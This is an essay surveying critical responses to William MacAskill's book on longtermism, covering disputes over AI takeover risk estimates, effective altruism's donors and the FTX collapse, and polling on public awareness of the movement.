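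Kelsey Piper, a journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, made the opposite complaint in the magazine Asterisk. She agreed with "99%" of the longtermist worldview but found the book lacking in the fear that most longtermists feel. In a footnote, MacAskill puts the chance of AI takeover this century at around 3 percent, and Piper wrote that most longtermists were substantially more pessimistic. They worried that training gives AI systems goals that nobody programmed directly and nobody knows how to check, which is an inconvenience while the systems are weak but could be a catastrophe once they are powerful. MacAskill thought it more likely that people would learn to set an AI's goals and then choose goals that reflected the narrow values of the twenty-first century.

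Piper argued that this technical disagreement changes what a longtermist should do. If people can set an AI's goals, it is crucial to improve their values first. If they can't, improving human values achieves little, because the AI won't have them anyway, and the priority is ensuring that humanity has a future at all.

Her argument is sound. If the chance of takeover were 30 percent rather than MacAskill's 3, better human values would still matter in the 70 percent of futures without a takeover, compared with 97 percent on his figure. Work on values would therefore lose only a little more than a quarter of its expected worth, while the possible benefit of preventing takeover would be ten times as large. So a pessimist should move effort towards AI safety mainly because there is more risk to remove, if somebody knows how to remove it.

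Alexander doubted that the case for AI safety needed longtermism. He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. He wrote that anyone under about 50 might be killed by AI along with everyone they knew, and that they could care about that without caring about the year 30,000. The forecaster Eli Lifland replied that longtermism is sometimes needed to put existential risks first. Alexander was not sure, because AI was the most cost-effective cause even in Lifland's analysis for people alive today, with only animal welfare close behind.

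Alexander's point also limits Setiya's argument. Setiya's one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction would save only 8,000 living people in expectation, but a 3 percent risk of an AI takeover that killed everyone would mean 240 million expected deaths among people already alive. Someone who gave no weight to the unborn would still have strong reason to reduce that risk, so the dispute would be about whether the 3 percent estimate was credible and whether anything could be done to lower the risk.

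These estimates date from 2022, and MacAskill has since turned to AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he was working on "AGI preparedness", which means taking seriously that human-level AI could arrive within a few years and looking for neglected problems about as important as AI takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover among the "grand challenges", along with concentrated power and value lock-in. A section of his later essay series, Forethought's *Better Futures*, is titled "Persistent path-dependence is likely, soon". He now treats AI as far more urgent than he did in the book, but he still worries about whose values will last as well as about losing control.

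### Knowing the future

Baggini thought that anyone bold enough to plan for the far future should also be modest about how much people can foresee or control. Nobody can say even what 2032 will be like, he wrote. But he acknowledged that MacAskill's advice depends less on distant forecasts than the subtitle *A Million-Year View* suggests, since the best way to protect the far future is usually to prevent disasters in the near one. He ended by using the book's optimism to argue against it. If 99 percent of people died, the remaining 80 million would be as many as were alive in about 2500 BC, and they would have modern knowledge. Perhaps humanity would therefore be fine in the long run, so he worried about the coming century instead.

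City Journal's reviewer was less sympathetic to the objection that nobody can know the future, and gave four replies. One is that ignorance doesn't justify indifference, since we should care about a possible asteroid impact even if we had no idea how likely it was. That is true, but we can care about a risk without knowing what to do about it, and for many long-term policies we don't know whether they would help or harm. Another reply is that the problem affects everyone, because almost every political project depends on predictions. But a government can see within a few years whether a new tax has worked, and it can't check a plan for the next ten thousand years that way.

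The reviewer also argued that if the future matters more than the present, a small chance of helping it is worth more than a large chance of helping people now. This is the weakest of the four replies. It assumes that we can tell a small chance of helping from a small chance of harming, which is what the critics deny. It also relies on the kind of reasoning about tiny probabilities that MacAskill avoids, and Piper wrote that she happened to know he did not believe in it. The remaining reply, that we can predict the future in general terms, is much better. For instance, we can predict that an asteroid impact would make extinction more likely. Such forecasts are enough to justify watching for asteroids or preparing for pandemics, but they do little to help us decide which values to spread.

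Piper made the same criticism using evidence from charity. Researchers at GiveWell, which evaluates charities for effective altruists, had spent more than a decade trying to work out how much good deworming tablets do, and had only slightly narrowed their range of estimates. Piper argued that it must be far harder to measure the effect of a moral campaign on people in a thousand years than the effect of a pill on children alive today. MacAskill shows that some people have changed history for centuries, but Piper wanted to know how many others tried and failed, and how many founded institutions that later abandoned their founders' values. Even abolition did not quite support his case, she thought, because the benefit to enslaved people and their children and grandchildren was enough to justify it.

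Schliesser found a similar gap in the book's economics. MacAskill expects growth to slow as new ideas become harder to find and populations shrink, and he cites the Stanford economist Chad Jones. But Jones wrote that the results of one such model "are not a forecast", and he mentioned that AI might keep living standards rising even with fewer people. Small errors in such a model grow the further ahead one looks.

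Piper's own solution was to aim at things people can check. Better protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new diseases would make a fatal pandemic less likely within decades, and engineers can find out whether they work. She argued that value lock-in is the main reason to think changing people's values now could matter as much, so anyone who doubts that lock-in is coming has little longtermist reason to try to change them.

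## Criticism of effective altruism's money and publicity, and the effect on public debate

Other critics were more concerned with who funded longtermists' work than with whether longtermists could check their results. Most wrote for newspapers and magazines, and they discussed the movement around MacAskill as much as his book.

### Donors and power

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, had been making the political case against longtermism for a year before the book came out. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres argued that longtermism goes far beyond ordinary long-term thinking, and recalled that effective altruists had encouraged young people to work on Wall Street or for petrochemical companies so they could donate more, a practice known as earning to give.

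In *Understanding "longtermism"*, a Salon article of 20 August 2022, Torres called longtermism a "quasi-religious" ideology and traced it to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk. Bostrom had estimated that at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people could one day live in computer simulations, and Torres took longtermists to believe that we must bring as many of them as possible into existence. This describes some of Bostrom's early work better than it describes MacAskill's book, in which he argues only that the long-term future should be a key priority. Torres also wrote that Bostrom wears an ankle buckle with instructions for freezing his body when he dies, but this has no bearing on whether future people matter.

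Zaitchik wrote in The New Republic that longtermism deserved attention because of "the billionaire politics it seeks to impose on the rest of us". Elon Musk had called What We Owe the Future "a close match for my philosophy". Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had granted the Centre for Effective Altruism $7.5 million in 2021 for research on the long-run future. Donors were offering up to five prizes of $100,000 for new blogs about effective altruism and longtermism.

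MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published on 17 October, was the most detailed account of the money before FTX collapsed. It describes how a political committee set up by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former Oxford researcher running for Congress in Oregon. Flynn had voted in two of the previous 30 elections and campaigned on economic growth and preparing for pandemics. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", and he lost the Democratic primary. The money got longtermist priorities onto television but also made voters suspicious of them.

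In the Washington Post, Christine Emba asked who could hold longtermists to account. In a passage quoted by City Journal, she wrote that people who don't exist yet "can't complain or criticize or interfere", which makes the future a more pleasant place to pursue one's interests than a community that might push back. She also accused longtermists of avoiding criticism of the systems that had made them rich. City Journal's reviewer replied that attacking unjust systems is hardly difficult or dangerous in the age of social media. At best, that answers her second complaint. Her first is stronger, because people who receive aid today can say when it has gone wrong, and researchers can measure its effects. GiveWell directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 and estimated that this saved more than 36,000 lives, or roughly $5,000 a life. Nobody can produce a comparable figure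 for AI safety. But the inability to complain isn't a reason for donors to ignore future people, since small children can't complain to donors either.

In the Wall Street Journal, Barton Swaim mainly objected to arrogance. He found it "mildly amusing" that a "35-year-old lifelong campus-dweller" should pronounce on the next million years. City Journal's reviewer thought this unfair, and it is, since a retired businessman would know no more about the subject. Joshua Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, makes a much better argument about expertise. The book presents Open Philanthropy as one of the few funders of pandemic preparedness before COVID-19, with a first grant in 2015 and more than $100 million since. Stein, who has postgraduate training in public health, replied that scholars had been warning of a severe respiratory pandemic since the mid-1990s and that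 President Bush had set out a $7 billion plan in 2005. Stein exaggerated when he put longtermists three decades behind the experts, since his own dates make it about two, but the book's claim was misleading, and readers could check it.

The philosopher Kathleen Stock complained in UnHerd that "geeky researchers" from abstract fields such as metaphysics were turning themselves into ethicists without the necessary empathy or life experience. Even if her description of the researchers is accurate, their arguments could still be sound. She also worried that MacAskill's readable style would attract people "with a lot of dosh to give away", and wrote that the book gives us a duty to have more children if they would be happy, which MacAskill denies.

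Setiya also reported an estimate that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. He named two billionaires among its "acolytes", Peter Thiel, who gave a keynote address at a 2013 summit, and Bankman-Fried, who converted as an undergraduate at MIT. These facts only introduce MacAskill, and Setiya's argument about adding people to the world doesn't depend on the movement's wealth. The $46 billion consists of pledges, and would last more than 75 years at the rate foundations close to the movement had been giving.

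Objections to effective altruism's donors are about how the movement behaves and don't show that its ideas are false, but money can distort the evidence for those ideas. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review that a few funders with "a very particular ideology" select, perhaps unconsciously, for ideas they already like. If so, agreement among longtermist researchers about the chance of an AI takeover is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagreed may have struggled to get grants. The selection can't be complete, since one of the movement's donors, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, co-founded the centre where Kemp works.

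### The charge of salesmanship

In *Selling "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022), a second Salon article published on 10 September, Torres accused the movement of hiding its real views to protect its image. The article's best evidence is MacAskill's 2019 post on how to define "longtermism". MacAskill thought strong longtermism "probably right" but recommended using "longtermism" on its own for the weaker view, because the public, policymakers and business leaders would find that view more attractive. Zaitchik made the same complaint about the book, which sets out strong longtermism only in an appendix, and called the milder version "a kind of gateway drug".

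MacAskill had already explained his choice in August, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He guessed that society spends about 0.1 percent of its resources on protecting future generations and said he would be very happy with 1 percent, so for now it makes no practical difference which view is right. He was also far more confident in the weaker view and "less happy to stand up in public and defend" the stronger one.

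This is a good reason for the book to defend the weaker claim, and a reader who reaches the appendix will find both definitions. But it doesn't fully explain his motives, because the podcast answer leaves out public appeal, which the 2019 post gives as a reason. The practical point is also true only of society as a whole, because someone with $1,000 to give, choosing between malaria nets and AI safety, needs to know now which view is right.

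Torres also noticed that the book says almost nothing about digital people, although MacAskill and Hilary Greaves had written in 2021 that the galaxy could hold 10<sup>45</sup> of them. When a Reddit user asked about this, MacAskill said he had wanted to discuss the topic but had run out of space. Torres guessed that MacAskill feared it would sound "too crazy-weird", a phrase from the user's question. Either explanation fits the facts. The omission made the book's argument more modest, since its estimate of 50 quadrillion future people is far smaller than 10<sup>45</sup>.

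Torres had less evidence for other claims. Toby Ord had put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, the odds of Russian roulette. Torres suggested that Ord chose this number because it was frightening enough to attract money but not so high as to seem hopeless. The only evidence for this is that the number was convenient. Torres also said that the movement's ultimate aim was to maximise "the fraction of the world's wealth controlled by longtermists". That phrase comes from one writer on the movement's online forum, who was considering whether longtermists should invest their money or spend it on winning converts. The writer thought that spreading longtermist values might matter just as much as increasing longtermists' share of wealth.

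Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had made a similar charge against Torres's earlier essays. She pointed out that Torres quoted Bostrom as saying our first four priorities should be to reduce existential risk, but omitted the opening words, which limit the claim to "standard utilitarians". Torres had also emphasized a passage in Nick Beckstead's 198-page doctoral thesis saying that it now seemed to him substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal. Balwit replied that other things are not equal, because donations achieve much more in poor countries, and that Beckstead had given thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on a graduate student's income.

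Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit got almost everything wrong and was defending her boss. The second charge concerns her motives and doesn't change the fact that the quotation left words out. But Beckstead's claim isn't harmless even in context. He argued that effects on the far future could make a rich person's life more important to save, and a longtermist has to explain why that should never guide policy. Zaitchik quoted the passage in The New Republic with its qualification intact, and it is still startling.

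### FTX and the later critics

FTX was an exchange that held customers' money while they traded digital currencies. In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm use the money. The exchange went bankrupt, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

FTX's collapse affected MacAskill through the Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried had started in February 2022. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, the fund gave out $132 million in 262 grants in its first four months, about $32 million of it for AI safety research. Its whole team resigned when FTX failed. Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, traced the connection to 2012, when MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn to give. MacAskill later advised the Future Fund, which committed $14 million to the Centre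 for Effective Altruism, which he had co-founded. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast had mentioned his advisory role when introducing him in August, so a critic could have objected to this conflict of interest without knowing about the fraud.

None of the reviewers predicted the fraud. MIT Technology Review came closest in October, when its reporter asked why the wealthy should decide where money goes if they may be extracting it from workers or the public, "as may be the case with some crypto executives". This was a suspicion about the industry, and the article gave no evidence about FTX. Stein began his review before the collapse and finished it afterwards. He thought the collapse had "clarified things" by showing that FTX's backers and the book had both suffered from too much confidence and too little expert advice. But professional investors missed the fraud as well, so we can learn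 little about philosophers in particular from their failure to spot it.

The political scientist Rob Reich and his co-author Lorenzo Manuali also wrote their review, *The Long, Long, Long Run*, after the collapse of FTX, but they mentioned FTX in only a clause. They drew openly on Torres's research into the movement's marketing to pose a dilemma. If longtermism means only that future people matter significantly, they argued, it is common sense and needs no new philosophy to support it. If it means strong longtermism, it is radical, and the book should have defended it openly. They quoted a 2019 draft by MacAskill and Greaves which said that we can often "simply ignore" the effects of our actions in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. MacAskill and Greaves later removed the passage, and MacAskill told a reporter that they feared it was misleading.

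A middle course between the two options is possible. Raising society's spending on the long-term future tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, would be a large change but would still leave almost everything for the present. Reich and Manuali argue more convincingly that danger to people now alive and their children is reason enough to work on AI safety and pandemics. Alexander had said much the same about AI before FTX collapsed.

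Crary thought FTX's collapse had changed the public mood. Journalists now faulted longtermists for indulging their donors' fantasies and never asking where the money came from. She called this criticism "correct as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete", because better donors would not solve the problem. In her view, effective altruists add up well-being from a detached standpoint and so cannot recognise injustices that depend on history, such as the treatment of Indigenous peoples. She had made this argument before the collapse, and Zaitchik had quoted an earlier version of it in his review.

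Effective altruists reply that they can evaluate social movements, not just malaria nets. Crary rejects this, but MacAskill's favourite example of doing good is the campaign against slavery, which shows that he, at least, can recognise a historical injustice. Crary's position would also undercut Setiya's. She denies that one can coherently ask, in the abstract, whether creating happy people is a moral gain, while Setiya thinks the question makes sense and that MacAskill answers it wrongly.

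### Who had heard of effective altruism

The launch convinced some observers that longtermism had reached a mass audience. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander joked that if the point of a book is publicity, MacAskill was "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". Piper saw advertisements everywhere and thought the general public had received the book well.

However, polling suggests that few Americans had heard of MacAskill before the book came out. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a poll of 6,130 Americans in April 2022, four months before publication. Only 2.1 percent said they had heard of him, and the pollsters didn't check whether they really had. They did check claims to have heard of effective altruism, because many people claim to know a term to avoid looking ignorant. They asked respondents to explain what it meant and graded the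 answers by a looser and a stricter standard. Some of those who passed the stricter test had probably looked up their answers, since about a tenth of them also claimed to have heard of "gastronomic realism", a very obscure term.

The same pollsters repeated the survey, which they describe in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), and Rethink Priorities published further results from 2025.

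| Survey of US adults | Said they had heard of effective altruism | Estimate after checks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 2.6% to 6.7% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 1% to 3% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1% to 2% |

Measured awareness was lower after the book came out, but the pollsters considered the 2023 figures roughly level with the earlier ones because small changes are hard to detect when so few people have heard of something. The margin of error on the 3 percent estimate runs from 1.7 to 4.4 percent, a range of about seven million American adults. Alexander later wrote that the book had sold 100,000 copies worldwide. Even if each copy had been bought by a different American, a survey of this size could not have detected the resulting rise in awareness.

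The surveys therefore rule out a large rise in public awareness of effective altruism, but not an effect on small groups such as officials, donors and academics. They also didn't measure opinions of longtermism. Awareness already varied with education. By the looser standard, 11.7 percent of people with graduate degrees had heard of effective altruism in 2022, compared with 3.7 percent of those whose education ended with high school.

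FTX's collapse was a far bigger news story than any book review, yet about 99 percent of the Americans who knew of effective altruism did not mention it, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023). Of 233 students who had come across the movement, 13 mentioned FTX. If so few people mentioned a fraud of that size, the reviews can hardly have changed what the general public thought. The effect was much larger inside the movement, where over 30 percent of those surveyed had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Few outsiders made the connection, but in *Pulse 2024* all nine respondents who alluded to FTX when explaining effective altruism viewed the movement negatively. They made up more than half of the respondents with a negative view.

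### Arguments about AI

Some specialists took up the reviews before the collapse. On 29 September 2022, Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who ran a programme on AI and equality, published the essay *Long-termism* with the Carnegie Council. *Long-termism* calls longtermism an "ethical Trojan horse". It quotes Emba's worry about longtermism's practical implications and Torres's warning, from 19 days earlier, that talk of digital people could divert attention from people alive now.

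Kaspersen and Wallach applied these points to AI. They asked readers to imagine a billionaire whose technology does harm today and might wipe out humanity later. To delay regulation, the billionaire could fund thinkers who concentrate on the later danger, so that the public feels somebody is dealing with it and worries less about the present harm. Kaspersen and Wallach feared that the United Nations would make such schemes seem respectable, because the Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda* proposed a "Futures Laboratory" to help governments "enhance long-termism".

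They were right that AI investors were paying for research on existential risk, but they named nobody who had done so to avoid regulation. They also quoted MacAskill suggesting that the world might want to regulate or slow some kinds of AI, an idea that an investor trying to avoid regulation would not want to fund. The essay is good evidence that two people working on AI ethics had read the critics and found them useful, but it doesn't show that the critics changed the pair's minds, since both already worked on AI's current harms.

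Critics made similar arguments in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and three colleagues objected that the letter focused on the hypothetical risks that interest longtermists and neglected the harm companies were already doing. Gebru had told MIT Technology Review in October 2022 that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence while people are starving. Emba, Torres, and Kaspersen and Wallach had made related points by then.

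The resemblance doesn't show influence. The book had been on sale for 87 days when FTX went bankrupt, and 19 days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave millions of people their own reasons to argue about AI. Reich and Manuali credited MacAskill with drawing attention to AI safety, but nobody can separate his effect on the debate from ChatGPT's. Torres had also published the political argument in 2021, before the book came out, so a critic of the open letter could have learned it from Torres without reading any reviews of *What We Owe the Future*. Torres was still making the argument in May 2023, in Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, which discusses why plutocrats prefer voluntary charity to giving up power.
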